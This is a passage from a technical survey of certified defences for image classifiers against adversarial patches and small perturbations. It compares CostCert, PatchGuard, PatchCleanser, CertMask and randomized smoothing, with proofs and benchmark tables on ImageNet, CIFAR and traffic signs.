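Under the unmasked test, the dog and the cat could each reach 7 votes and pass the panda's 6. Because two rivals could pass the panda, the image is only 3-certified, which guarantees nothing when there are three labels. The masked test gives the same result if three of the panda's six remaining votes come from neighbouring copies, because the panda then drops to 3 votes while the dog and the cat keep 4 each.

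But the attacker has three votes in total. Lifting one rival to 6 takes two of them, so the proof fails for k = 1. Lifting both takes $2 + 2 = 4$, one more than the attacker has. If the patch covers fewer panda copies, the attacker needs even more votes, so the image is 2-certified.

The calculation also gives the smallest k for which an image can be certified:

1. For one patch position, count the clean votes of every label and sort the rivals.
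2. Go down the sorted list, adding up the gaps, and stop as soon as the total exceeds $\Delta$. The number of rivals added so far is the smallest k for that position.
3. Repeat for the other positions and take the largest result.

If the total never exceeds the budget, the smallest k equals the number of classes. Once the base classifier has labelled the copies, certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set takes 1,048 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds per image. Checking every way an attacker could divide 50 votes among 999 rival classes would be infeasible, since there are about $10^{86}$ of them.

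### Where the proof is still cautious

CostCert treats every tie as a loss, even where the tie-breaking rule is known. Levine and Feizi break ties by label order, which favours the true label in some cases. A proof that used this rule could show that the attacker needs one more vote to move some rivals above the true label.

The test also uses a single budget for all patch positions, equal to the largest number of copies that any patch can touch. If patches at some positions touched fewer copies, this budget would overstate how many votes an attacker could change there. With bands that wrap around the image, a patch touches exactly $\Delta$ copies at every position, so using a single budget doesn't weaken the test.

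A more important assumption is that the attacker can choose the base classifier's label for every copy the patch touches. But some bands overlap the patch by only one column, and the attacker may not be able to make the classifier assign an arbitrary label to such a band. Neighbouring bands also share most of their pixels, so one patch would have to produce the right mixture of labels across all of them. Checking whether a patch can do this would require analysing the transformer itself, and CostCert uses only the transformer's votes.

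Under these assumptions, the test is exact. If $C_k \le \Delta$, some division of the touched votes brings k rivals level with the true label. Certifying more images therefore requires different votes, or a proof that the attacker can't produce certain votes.

The argument depends on each copy casting at most one vote. Levine and Feizi let the base classifier vote for several labels on one copy, hoping this would help when there are many classes. In that design, an attacker could use one touched copy to promote five rivals at once, so giving each rival the full budget would be correct.

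### Why a longer list is easier to defend

A larger k helps regardless of how the remaining votes are spread. The true label can fall out of the top k only if k other labels each have at least as many votes as it does. This is impossible if the true label keeps more than $1/(k+1)$ of all votes, because those k + 1 labels together would need more votes than there are.

| k | Share that guarantees a place | Votes out of 224 |
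|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1/2 | 113 |
| 2 | more than 1/3 | 75 |
| 3 | more than 1/4 | 57 |
| 5 | more than 1/6 | 38 |
| 10 | more than 1/11 | 21 |

CostCert can often certify an image with even fewer votes for the true label, because clean votes for the wrong labels may be scattered. Suppose that a patch touches 50 copies and that the true label has 30 of the 174 clean votes. If the other 144 went to 144 different labels, each rival would need 29 more votes to tie. The attacker's 50 votes could bring one rival level but not two, which would take 58, so the image is 2-certified with 13% of all 224 votes.

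The difference between the tests is clearest with large patches. Zhou and colleagues found 2,365 ImageNet images, nearly 5% of the validation set, for which the base classifier labelled all 224 copies correctly. A patch 96 pixels wide touches 96 + 19 − 1 = 114 copies, leaving the true label with 110 votes. An attacker can put one rival first by giving it all 114 votes, so these images are not 1-certified. The attacker would need 220 votes to put two rivals ahead, so CostCert certifies all 2,365 images at k = 2.

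Both older tests certify these images only at k = 1,000, where the list contains every class. In the unmasked test, each of the 999 rivals starts with zero votes, receives 114 and passes the true label's 110, so no smaller k is enough.

In the masked test, the mask is wide enough to delete all 110 remaining votes when they come from neighbouring copies. The true label's lower bound is then zero, which ties with the upper bounds of 999 rivals that have no clean votes. The masked classifier really can lose all its evidence for the true label, so this is not only a weakness of the proof. Under the strict inequality that Xiang and colleagues use, these 999 ties would not have counted against the image.

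For an image with 224 correct votes, CostCert can certify patches up to 93 pixels wide at k = 1, 131 at k = 2 and 168 at k = 5. A square patch 168 pixels wide covers 56% of the image. The unmasked test can only certify patches up to 93 pixels wide at any k below 1,000.

### Results on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues rebuilt PatchGuard on the transformer, with and without its mask, so that all three proofs start from the same base classifier. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

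| k | Unmasked: 1%, 2%, 3% patches | PatchGuard with mask: 1%, 2%, 3% | CostCert: 1%, 2%, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.1, 41.0, 37.0 | 48.1, 43.5, 40.0 | 46.1, 41.0, 37.0 |
| 2 | 53.1, 47.2, 42.8 | 57.2, 52.5, 48.7 | 57.2, 52.8, 49.5 |
| 3 | 56.0, 49.8, 45.1 | 61.6, 57.1, 53.3 | 63.2, 59.4, 56.5 |
| 4 | 57.5, 51.2, 46.4 | 64.5, 60.0, 56.2 | 66.9, 63.6, 60.8 |
| 5 | 58.5, 52.1, 47.2 | 66.5, 62.2, 58.3 | 69.6, 66.4, 64.0 |

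CostCert and the unmasked test use the same classifier and the same votes, and differ only in the arithmetic of the proof. At k = 5, counting the attacker's budget once adds 11.1, 14.3 and 16.8 points for the three patch sizes. The additional images were just as hard to attack before, but the older test could not certify them.

PatchGuard still leads at k = 1, by 2 to 3 points. With only one rival there is no budget to share, so CostCert has no advantage over the unmasked test, while PatchGuard still benefits from its mask. The true label must lead the strongest rival by more than $\Delta$ clean votes without a mask, but only by more than $M$ with a mask, where $M$ is the number of votes the true label loses to the second window. $M$ is at most $\Delta$ because the window is $\Delta$ copies wide, and it is smaller whenever some copies in that window voted for another label. From k = 2 onwards,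 sharing the budget helps at least as much as the mask.

The mask also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 70.3% to between 69.4% and 68.5% for top-1 and from 87.7% to between 86.0% and 84.4% for top-5, depending on the patch size it must cover. Salman and colleagues call PatchGuard's guarantees "brittle" because they depend on a mask size chosen in advance. CostCert uses the patch size only in the proof, so one classifier works for every size. Zhou and colleagues note that CostCert's argument could also be applied to the masked classifier, but they did not test this.

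The table also helps explain why certified top-5 accuracy is higher than certified top-1 accuracy. Splitting the gain in the same way as for the original PatchGuard gives these figures for the two tests without a mask:

| Patch size | From higher clean accuracy, both tests | From a larger certified share, unmasked test | From a larger certified share, CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.4 points | 1.0 | 12.1 |
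| 2% | 10.1 points | 1.0 | 15.3 |
| 3% | 9.2 points | 1.0 | 17.8 |

CostCert shows that the true label is much harder to push out of a longer list. The older, unmasked test hid this because it let the attacker's budget grow with the number of rival labels. Its results alone would suggest that top-5 guarantees are more common almost entirely because top-5 accuracy is an easier measure.

The benefit is also less concentrated in the second label than it was for PatchGuard on BagNet. Against 1% patches, going from k = 1 to k = 2 adds 11.1 of CostCert's 23.5 points, and the next three steps add 6.0, 3.7 and 2.7. With each extra place on the list, the attacker has to use votes to raise one more wrong label above the true one.

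Against 2% patches, 21.3% of the images have their true label in the top five but no guarantee that it stays there. In these images, some patch position leaves few clean votes for the true label, probably because the recognisable part of the object fills only a few bands. If no clean votes are left, every other label ties with the true one without any of the attacker's votes, and no k below 1,000 gives a guarantee. Salman and colleagues expect such images to be difficult for column voting even without an attack, since most bands don't contain the recognisable part.

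### Results on CIFAR-100

The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs Zhou and colleagues enlarged to 224 pixels. They used patches 14 and 35 pixels wide, which cover 0.4% and 2.4% of the enlarged image:

| k | Clean, without mask | Unmasked: 0.4%, 2.4% patches | PatchGuard with mask: 0.4%, 2.4% | CostCert: 0.4%, 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7 | 53.7, 40.7 | 54.5, 43.3 | 53.7, 40.7 |
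| 2 | 82.3 | 61.2, 47.5 | 63.5, 52.5 | 63.6, 53.6 |
| 3 | 86.1 | 64.8, 50.5 | 68.3, 57.9 | 69.5, 60.2 |
| 5 | 90.2 | 68.1, 53.3 | 74.0, 63.9 | 75.9, 68.4 |

PatchGuard again leads at k = 1 and falls behind from k = 2 onward. At k = 5, CostCert's lead over it grows from 1.9 points with the small patch to 4.5 with the larger one. The methods rank in the same order on German traffic signs, which suggests that the improvement comes from the counting argument and not from a peculiarity of ImageNet.

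### Large patches and the smallest k

Zhou and colleagues also increased the patch width from 16 to 112 pixels in steps of 16. At 96 pixels, or 18% of the image, neither older test certified any images on any dataset, while CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images, depending on the dataset and whether k was 5 or 10. The older tests cannot certify any image at this size because, even if every vote is for the true label, the attacker controls more votes than remain clean.

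The smallest certified k per image shows how abruptly the tests fail. In the unmasked test, once the true label's clean votes drop to $\Delta$ or below at any position, every rival passes and the smallest k jumps to 1,000. On ImageNet with 16-pixel patches, the smallest k averaged 333 without the mask, so close to a third of the images must have been at 1,000. With the mask, the average was 199. The median reached 1,000 at a patch width of 48 pixels without the mask and 80 pixels with it.

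CostCert's smallest k rises more gradually as the patch grows, because an attacker still has to use some votes to overtake a true label that has few clean votes. For a picture of a marmot, all three tests give k = 1 with a 16-pixel patch. With a 48-pixel patch, the smallest k is 1,000 for the unmasked test, 7 for PatchGuard and 4 for CostCert. At 80 pixels, CostCert needs k = 11 and the other two need k = 1,000. Knowing that the true label is in the top 11 out of 1,000 is still informative, although a person would have to look through 11 suggestions to benefit.

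CostCert inherits column voting's low accuracy on clean images, which has become its main disadvantage at k = 1. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested defences against 32-pixel patches on ImageNet. A recent voting defence reached 71.4% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified top-1 accuracy. PatchCURE, which hides small parts of the picture and leaves the rest visible, reached 81.4% and 53.4%. Its certified accuracy is slightly higher than CostCert's at k = 2.

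The group's later work has concentrated on defences that hide small parts of the image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a method that is guaranteed to detect patches, and MRCert, from October 2026, protects only the first label. The proofs behind PatchCURE and similar recovery defences are hard to extend to larger k because they require the base classifier to give the true label on every masked copy of the image.

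## PatchCleanser and CertMask: strong guarantees on the first label only

A voting defence gives its base classifier only a narrow band of the picture, while a masking defence hides one block and leaves the rest visible. If the block covers the patch, the classifier receives an almost complete picture with no adversarial pixels. Ordinary networks classify such pictures well, so masking can certify the first label for many more ImageNet images than voting can. This weakens the case for certifying only that the correct label is among the top five.

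### How PatchCleanser places its masks

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, introduced the defence that later masking work builds on. It only changes the pixels that go into the classifier, so it works with any network. The defender doesn't know where the patch is and therefore needs a set of masks such that, wherever the patch lies, at least one mask covers it completely. A mask at every possible position would mean tens of thousands of runs per image, but larger masks can stand further apart. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch at most $p$ pixels wide and $t$ mask positions along each side, the spacing $s$ and the mask width $m$ are

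$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{t} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1.$$

The default is six mask positions along each side of the image. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the masks are 64 pixels wide and spaced 33 pixels apart. Each of the 36 masks hides 8% of the image, and every one of the 37,249 possible patch positions lies entirely within at least one mask.

### Two rounds of masking

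PatchCleanser first classifies the 36 masked copies. If they all get the same label, as they usually do on a clean image, it returns that label. If a patch is present, the copies tend to disagree. A picture of a dog might get "dog" on the one copy where a mask hides the patch and "cat" on most copies, where the patch is still visible, so a majority vote would return "cat".

The second round therefore checks every copy whose label differed from the majority label. PatchCleanser keeps that copy's mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the resulting copies get the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it discards the copy it was checking. If it discards every copy it checks, it returns the majority label from the first round.

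The proof needs one condition on the clean image. With $F$ for the base classifier and $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of masks, every pair of masks must leave the true label in first place:

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y_0 \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}.$$

The pairs include each mask combined with itself, so checking the condition takes 36 + 630 = 666 runs. Suppose that an image passes and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask, say R, covers the patch. Any copy that includes R contains none of the attacker's pixels, so it is identical to a copy of the clean image and gets the true label. PatchCleanser has three ways of returning a label, and none of them can now return a wrong one:

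1. The first round can't be unanimous on a wrong label, because the copy under R gets the true one.
2. A wrong candidate in the second round must come from a mask that leaves some of the patch visible. Adding R to that mask produces a copy with the true label, so the copies disagree and PatchCleanser discards the candidate.
3. If the majority label is wrong, the copy under R is among the candidates. All its two-masked copies get the true label, so PatchCleanser returns it before falling back on the majority.

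A single round of masking could not give this guarantee. Suppose the copy under mask A is labeled "dog", the copy under mask B is labeled "cat", and all the others are labeled "toaster". A dog picture with its patch under A could produce these labels, and so could a cat picture with its patch under B. The label of a copy with both masks distinguishes the two cases, because that copy contains no adversarial pixels in either case.

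The condition is strict, since one wrong label among 666 copies loses the certificate, and two masks together can hide 16% of the picture. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy is generally lower for small objects. It also varies by class, from 100% for hamsters and African hunting dogs to 4% for "screen" and the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed.

### Accuracy and cost on ImageNet

PatchCleanser with ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, had a clean top-1 accuracy of 83.9% and a certified top-1 accuracy of 62.1% against 2% patches. The same network without a defence reached 84.8% on clean images. Certified accuracy was 66.4% against 1% patches and 59.0% against 3% patches. The best earlier result against 2% patches was PatchGuard's 26.0%.

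PatchCleanser's certified accuracy depends heavily on how well the network classifies images with missing pixels. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on pictures with two randomly placed squares blanked out, which raised certified accuracy against 2% patches from 41.6% to 53.0% for a ResNet and from 59.4% to 62.1% for the transformer. Without such training, the defence can lower accuracy. Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser reduced an ordinarily trained ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6% on German traffic signs carrying real adversarial patches. Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, replaced the random squares with the masks on which the network performs worst.

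PatchCleanser is much slower than an undefended classifier. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image, about 40 times the 17 milliseconds for the transformer alone. With only four masks, each hiding a third of the picture, the time fell to 79 milliseconds and certified accuracy to 44.3%, still higher than CostCert's 41.0% for the first label. Attacked images can take longer because they trigger more second-round checks. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant that settles disagreements by comparing two masks at a time, which needs at most 71 runs with 36 masks. It has the same guarantee but slightly lower clean accuracy.

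### CertMask's higher figures

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report much higher numbers in *CertMask* with the same kind of transformer. Against 2% patches on ImageNet, they report a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a certified accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 64.9% for the strongest earlier transformer defence they list. Their certified accuracy is 77.6% for 1% patches and 74.0% for 3% patches.

CertMask uses one round of smaller masks, 48 pixels wide for a 32-pixel patch, placed so that every patch position lies under six of them. If all masked copies agree, it returns their label. If they disagree and some label appears exactly six times, it returns that label, on the reasoning that six copies are free of the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

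The number of runs CertMask needs grows in proportion to the number of masks, not its square, and Lyu and colleagues present this as a large saving. But CertMask needs many more masks. Their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 for 2% patches and about 3,750 for 1% patches. PatchCleanser needs 36 runs for most clean images and never classifies more than 666 different copies of an image.

A more serious problem with the guarantee is that none of the four theorems in *CertMask* proves that the voting rule returns the true label under attack. They only concern how many masks it takes to cover a patch. The rule can fail under the usual assumption that an attacker can dictate the label of any copy in which the patch is visible. For example, if a dog picture has six clean copies out of 1,176, the attacker can make the classifier label one more copy "dog" and the other 1,169 "toaster". "Dog" then has seven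 votes, and because no label has exactly six, CertMask returns "toaster".

CertMask's reported numbers are also odd for a recovery guarantee. Its certified accuracy against 3% patches is highest, at 78.6%, when only one mask covers each patch position. In that setting only one masked copy is clean, and it can't be told apart from any other copy whose label appears once. The figures look more like the share of images on which every singly masked copy is classified correctly, a condition better suited to detecting attacks. Minority Reports, an older masking defence that only detects patches, reached 74.3% against 2% patches when Xiang and colleagues tested it. Unless someone proves that CertMask's rule works, its 75.5% should not count as certified recovery.

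### One label from masking or five from voting

The table lists the percentage of certified top-1 accuracy from masking alongside CostCert's results, also in percent, at the same patch sizes. The masking figure for traffic signs comes from Saxena and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50.

| Dataset and patch size | CostCert, top-1 | PatchCleanser, top-1 | CostCert, top-5 | CertMask, top-1 as reported |
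|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 46.1 | 66.4 | 69.6 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet, 2% | 41.0 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 75.5 |
| ImageNet, 3% | 37.0 | 59.0 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 40.7 | 69.2 | 68.4 | |
| GTSRB, 2.4% | 30.1 | 60.0 | 66.8 | |

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certifies the first label about as often as CostCert certifies that the correct label is in the top three or four. Against 2% patches, CostCert's certified accuracy with five labels is only 4.3 points higher than PatchCleanser's with one. On CIFAR-100, PatchCleanser certifies slightly more images with one label than CostCert does with five. Someone who needs a single answer therefore has little reason to choose a voting method such as CostCert.

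Both defences use ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which makes the comparison fairer, but their weights differ because PatchCleanser's network was trained on images with two holes in them and CostCert's on narrow bands. On traffic signs the networks themselves differ, and Saxena and colleagues tested 2,000 images, while CostCert's figure covers all 12,630.

PatchCleanser also needs to know the patch size to make its masks. A patch 33 pixels wide can extend beyond every mask in a set built for 32 pixels, so the guarantee no longer holds. For CostCert, a 33-pixel patch only raises the attack budget in the proof from 50 votes to 51. PatchCleanser users can overestimate the size to be safe, but then fewer images are certified. Masks built for 64-pixel patches, which have four times the area of 32-pixel ones, certify 46.1% of ImageNet images.

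PatchCleanser can handle patches of different shapes by combining masks of several shapes, whereas column voting can't protect against a line across the image. Six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels, but using them all lowered certified accuracy on 500 test images from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two separate 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% patch.

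The compute that CostCert and PatchCleanser need is hard to compare by counting runs, because CostCert's 224 copies of the image are mostly blank and take little compute to classify, while PatchCleanser uses fewer copies that are nearly full.

### Can masking certify a list of labels?

PatchCleanser could return its usual answer followed by any four other labels, which would make every 1-certified image 5-certified. Its certified top-5 accuracy on ImageNet against 2% patches would then be at least 62.1%. Zhou and colleagues therefore go too far, taken literally, when they state in the CostCert paper that masking cannot give top-k guarantees because its theory "heavily relies on the full consensus of mutants" (the masked copies).

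The harder problem is to certify additional images, those whose true label ranks near the top for every masked copy but not always first. Many pictures of screens may be like this, since ImageNet also has classes for monitors and televisions. The following reasoning about PatchCleanser's theorem is not a published result.

The proof uses agreement in the second round. A mask that covers the patch must pass the test, and any mask that passes must yield the true label. Both hold for single labels because one clean copy with the true label is enough to spoil agreement on a wrong one. (Detection is less demanding. Zhou and colleagues' method from December 2025 can certify images whose masked copies get different labels.)

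A top-k extension would have the classifier return its k highest labels for each masked copy, and would require only that the true label be in every two-masked list of the clean image. The natural test in the second round is whether all the lists for a given first mask share a label. A first mask that covers the patch still passes, with the true label among those shared, but one that leaves the patch visible can pass too. Its one clean list contains the true label and k − 1 others, and the attacker can make one of those others appear in all the remaining lists.

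Here is an example with three masks and k = 2. The picture shows a dog, and only mask A covers the patch:

| Masks applied | Two highest labels |
|---|---|
| A | dog, wolf |
| A and B | dog, fox |
| A and C | dog, cat |
| B | fox, toaster |
| C | cat, toaster |
| B and C | fox, cat |

"Dog" is in every list that involves A, "fox" in every list that involves B, and "cat" in every list that involves C. The same six lists could have come from a fox picture with a patch under B or a cat picture with a patch under C. A defender who sees only these lists has to return all three labels to be sure of including the right one, but k is 2.

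With more masks, the safe answer can become much longer. Suppose k = 5 and there are 36 masks. Each two-masked copy belongs to two first masks, so its five labels must include every label that either mask contributes. If the largest contribution has three labels, each of the other 35 masks can add at most two new ones, so the answer has at most 3 + 35 × 2 = 73 labels. No other size of largest contribution allows more. For k = 1, the same calculation gives a single label, as in the original theorem. Real lists would overlap heavily and the answer would usually be much shorter, but the guarantee would no longer be for the top five.

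A stricter condition keeps the answer at k labels. PatchCleanser's theorem holds for any function of the image, so the set of five highest labels can replace the single label. If all 666 two-masked copies of a clean image have the same five highest labels, in any order, PatchCleanser will return exactly that set under attack. But the fourth and fifth labels often have very little evidence behind them, so hiding part of the image could easily change them. A defender could instead return the usual single label together with a stable set of four, which certifies an image if either proof succeeds and never exceeds five labels.

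The closest published system, *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025), treats each label separately. It handles photographs that contain several objects by turning the classifier into a series of yes-or-no classifiers, one per class, and applying PatchCleanser to each. Performance is measured by average precision, which summarises how many of the reported objects are really there, across different levels of strictness. On MS-COCO, a dataset with 80 classes of everyday objects, average precision was 85.3% on clean images, and the certified figure was 44.9% against patches covering 2% of the image.

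About three points of that arise because one patch can't be in two places. If a patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog and the bicycle, and only a patch near the top could hide the people, no single patch can hide all three. CostCert avoids a similar double counting by counting each vote only once.

PatchDEMUX doesn't limit the number of labels it returns, but its method suggests a way to certify a short list. Suppose the true label provably stays on the list under any attack. If no patch position lets more than four wrong labels join it, the list never exceeds five labels and the image is 5-certified. The wrong labels can differ between masked copies of the image, which a fixed set of five would not allow. Jacob and colleagues did not measure this condition, and there appears to be no published masking certificate for the top k, so it is unknown how many ImageNet images would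 meet it.

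## Randomized smoothing: top-k guarantees against small changes across the image

Voting and masking both rely on the patch leaving most of the image unchanged. If an attacker changes every pixel very slightly, there are no clean votes and no mask can hide the attack. Proofs against such attacks assume a limit on the total size of the change but allow it anywhere in the image. The usual measure of size is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which are scaled from 0 to 1.

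A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 colour values. A perturbation with a norm of 0.5 could change one value by half its range, or every value by about a third of a brightness step (out of 255), which nobody would see. Turning a single black pixel white has a norm of √3, or about 1.73, so a guarantee up to 0.5 doesn't cover even a one-pixel patch.

### Ranking labels by how often they appear under noise

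Randomized smoothing works with any trained classifier. It makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, and runs the classifier on each one. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets label $i$. The smoothed classifier ranks the labels by these probabilities and returns the top k.

Here every noisy copy contains the attacker's change. The proof works because, when the change is small, almost any noisy copy of the attacked image could also have come from the original with a similar probability, so the label frequencies can't change much.

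Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ for its inverse. If some set of labels has a total probability $p$ on the original image, then after a perturbation of norm $r$ its total lies between

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

With σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of norm 0.5, a label predicted for 84% of the noisy copies keeps at least 50%, and a label predicted for 40% ends up between 11% and 77%. These limits hold for any classifier because, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, smoothing can bound the average of any function with a limited range. The worst case is a classifier whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation.

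### The certified radius for k labels

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used these limits in 2019 to certify the top-ranked label. Jia, Cao and colleagues extended the guarantee to larger k in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For a chosen label $l$, their theorem gives a certified radius $R_l$ such that $l$ stays in the top k under every perturbation with a norm below $R_l$. To measure certified accuracy, researchers set $l$ to the true label, which a deployed system does not know.

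The theorem uses these quantities:

- $\underline{p_l}$ is a lower bound on the probability of label $l$.
- $\overline{p}_i$ is an upper bound on the probability of each rival $i$.
- $S_t$ contains the $t$ weakest of the $k$ strongest rivals, judged by their upper bounds, for $t$ from 1 to $k$.
- $\overline{p}_{S_t}$ is an upper bound on the total probability of the labels in $S_t$.

The radius $R_l$ is the unique solution of

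$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_l}) - \frac{R_l}{\sigma}\right) = \min_{1 \le t \le k}\; \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\overline{p}_{S_t}) + \frac{R_l}{\sigma}\right).$$

The left side is the lowest probability an attacker can give label $l$. The right side is an upper bound on the probability the attacker can give the weakest of $k$ rival labels.

The theorem divides by $t$ because k rival classes must all overtake the label at once. The total probability of any $t$ of them is limited, and the smallest of those probabilities can't exceed their average, which is the total divided by $t$. This holds for every $t$, so the theorem uses the value that gives the tightest limit.

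Suppose σ = 0.5, the true label has 40% of the copies, and two rivals have 30% each. The radius at k = 1 is 0.068. A proof that used only one rival's probability would give the same 0.068 at k = 2, as if the attacker could raise each rival separately. With $t = 2$, the rivals must share their combined probability, and the radius rises to 0.089. CostCert makes the same correction by letting an attacker use each vote only once.

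For other images, considering one rival gives the larger guarantee. Suppose one rival gets 50% of the copies, the true label gets 40%, and ten other labels get 1% each. There is no guarantee at k = 1, because the true label isn't first even without an attack. To push it out of the top two, an attacker must also raise a label that starts at 1%, which takes a perturbation of norm 0.52. Considering both rivals together would guarantee only 0.13, so the theorem uses $t = 1$.

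Jia and colleagues also prove that the radius is the largest possible given only these bounds, as long as the bounds are consistent with one another. For any larger perturbation, some classifier with the same label probabilities would drop the label from its top k. A real network may be harder to attack than that classifier, but proving a larger radius requires extra information about the network. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) proves a larger radius for the first label using a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

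### A simple formula for the radius

The equation has a simple solution when the only available bound is a lower bound $p$ on the true label's probability. All the rivals together then have at most $1 - p$, and the tightest limit comes from sharing this among all k. As with votes, the true label is safe while it keeps more than $1/(k+1)$ of the total. Setting $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma)$ equal to $1/(k+1)$ and solving for $R$ gives

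$$R = \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(p) + \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{k}{k+1}\right)\right].$$

For p = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, the first term is −0.253. At k = 1 the second term is zero, so the radius would be negative and there is no guarantee. At k = 5 the second term is 0.967, and the radius is 0.5 × 0.714 = 0.36. A perturbation of that size could at worst lower the true label's share of the copies from 40% to 16.7% and raise five other labels to the same share.

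| k | Radius when p = 0.4 | Smallest p for a radius of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 84% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 37% |

The second term doesn't depend on the image, so going from k = 1 to k = 5 at σ = 0.5 adds 0.48 to every radius this formula gives.

The formula gives a conservative radius because it allows for the case where one rival could hold all the remaining probability. If the strongest rival has at most 20%, the full theorem gives a radius of 0.15 even at k = 1. Delattre and colleagues note that separate bounds for the rivals matter most when the top label has fewer than half the copies, which happens more often with strong noise.

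### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute $p_l$ exactly for a neural network, because there are infinitely many possible noisy copies. Jia and colleagues classify 100,000 of them and derive bounds from the label counts. They set the error probability α to 0.001, so on any one image the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large.

Their main method bounds every label separately. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so each bound gets an error probability of 0.001/1,000, or one in a million. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most 0.001. This correction loosens the bounds only slightly with 100,000 copies. If 40,000 of them get the true label, its lower bound is about 39.5% without the correction and 39.3% with it. If 4,000 out of only 10,000 copies did, the bounds would be about 38.5% and 37.7%.

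The alternative is to bound only the true label and use the simple formula, which needs no correction. Jia and colleagues found that separate bounds certify more images at small radii, while the simple formula certifies more at large ones. A large radius usually requires the classifier to assign the true label to most of the noisy copies, which leaves so few for the other labels that bounding them separately adds nothing. For top-1 certification, Delattre and colleagues propose a compromise that uses a small initial sample to merge unlikely classes into one group and then corrects only for the number of groups.

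Sampling also limits how large a radius can be. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is only 99.993%. At σ = 0.5, the simple formula then gives a radius of at most 1.9 for k = 1 and 2.4 for k = 5.

The guarantee is therefore statistical, unlike CostCert's, which comes from counting every vote. With smoothing, an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. Over 10,000 images, one should expect up to ten radii that are too large. A smaller α reduces this number, and Jia and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly changed with the confidence level. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that, for a given number of samples, lowering the chance of a false certificate raises the chance of rejecting an image that is robust.

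The theorem describes the exact ranking, but a deployed system has to estimate it from samples. Jia and colleagues' prediction procedure compares each of the top k labels with the next one down and returns no answer if any of these differences could be due to chance. An attack close to the certified radius may leave the true label almost tied with competing labels. The label is still in the exact top k, but the procedure may well abstain, and the user then gets no list. The procedure can also abstain because the second and third labels are close, even though their order doesn't affect which labels are in the top five.

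The sampling also takes a lot of computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, say it usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image, compared with 224 for column voting. Their method replaces most of these runs with an approximate formula for the effect of noise on the network's output. It ran up to 494 times faster on small devices, but it certifies only the top label. Its confidence interval covers only the error from sampling the approximation, so the guarantee also depends on how accurate the approximation is.

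### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Jia and colleagues used networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy pictures, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, next to the chance rate for a list of k labels:

| Dataset | k | Certified accuracy | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 46.6% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 57.8% | 0.3% |
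| ImageNet | 5 | 62.8% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 45.2% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 58.8% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 67.2% | 30% |

Certified accuracy rises more on CIFAR-10 (22 points between k = 1 and k = 3) than on ImageNet (16.2 points between k = 1 and k = 5), but the chance rate rises by 20 points on CIFAR-10 and by only 0.4 on ImageNet. A top-5 list on ImageNet therefore still gives a lot of information about the image.

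Against patches, the lead of top-5 over top-1 grew as the attack became stronger. Here, as the required radius increases, the lead stays about the same on ImageNet and shrinks on CIFAR-10. A possible reason is that, in the simple formula, a larger k adds a fixed amount to each image's radius. The number of extra images certified then depends on how many had a radius just below the required one, and that number need not grow as the required radius increases.

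The defender also has to choose σ. Stronger noise makes larger radii possible but hides more detail, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Better base classifiers

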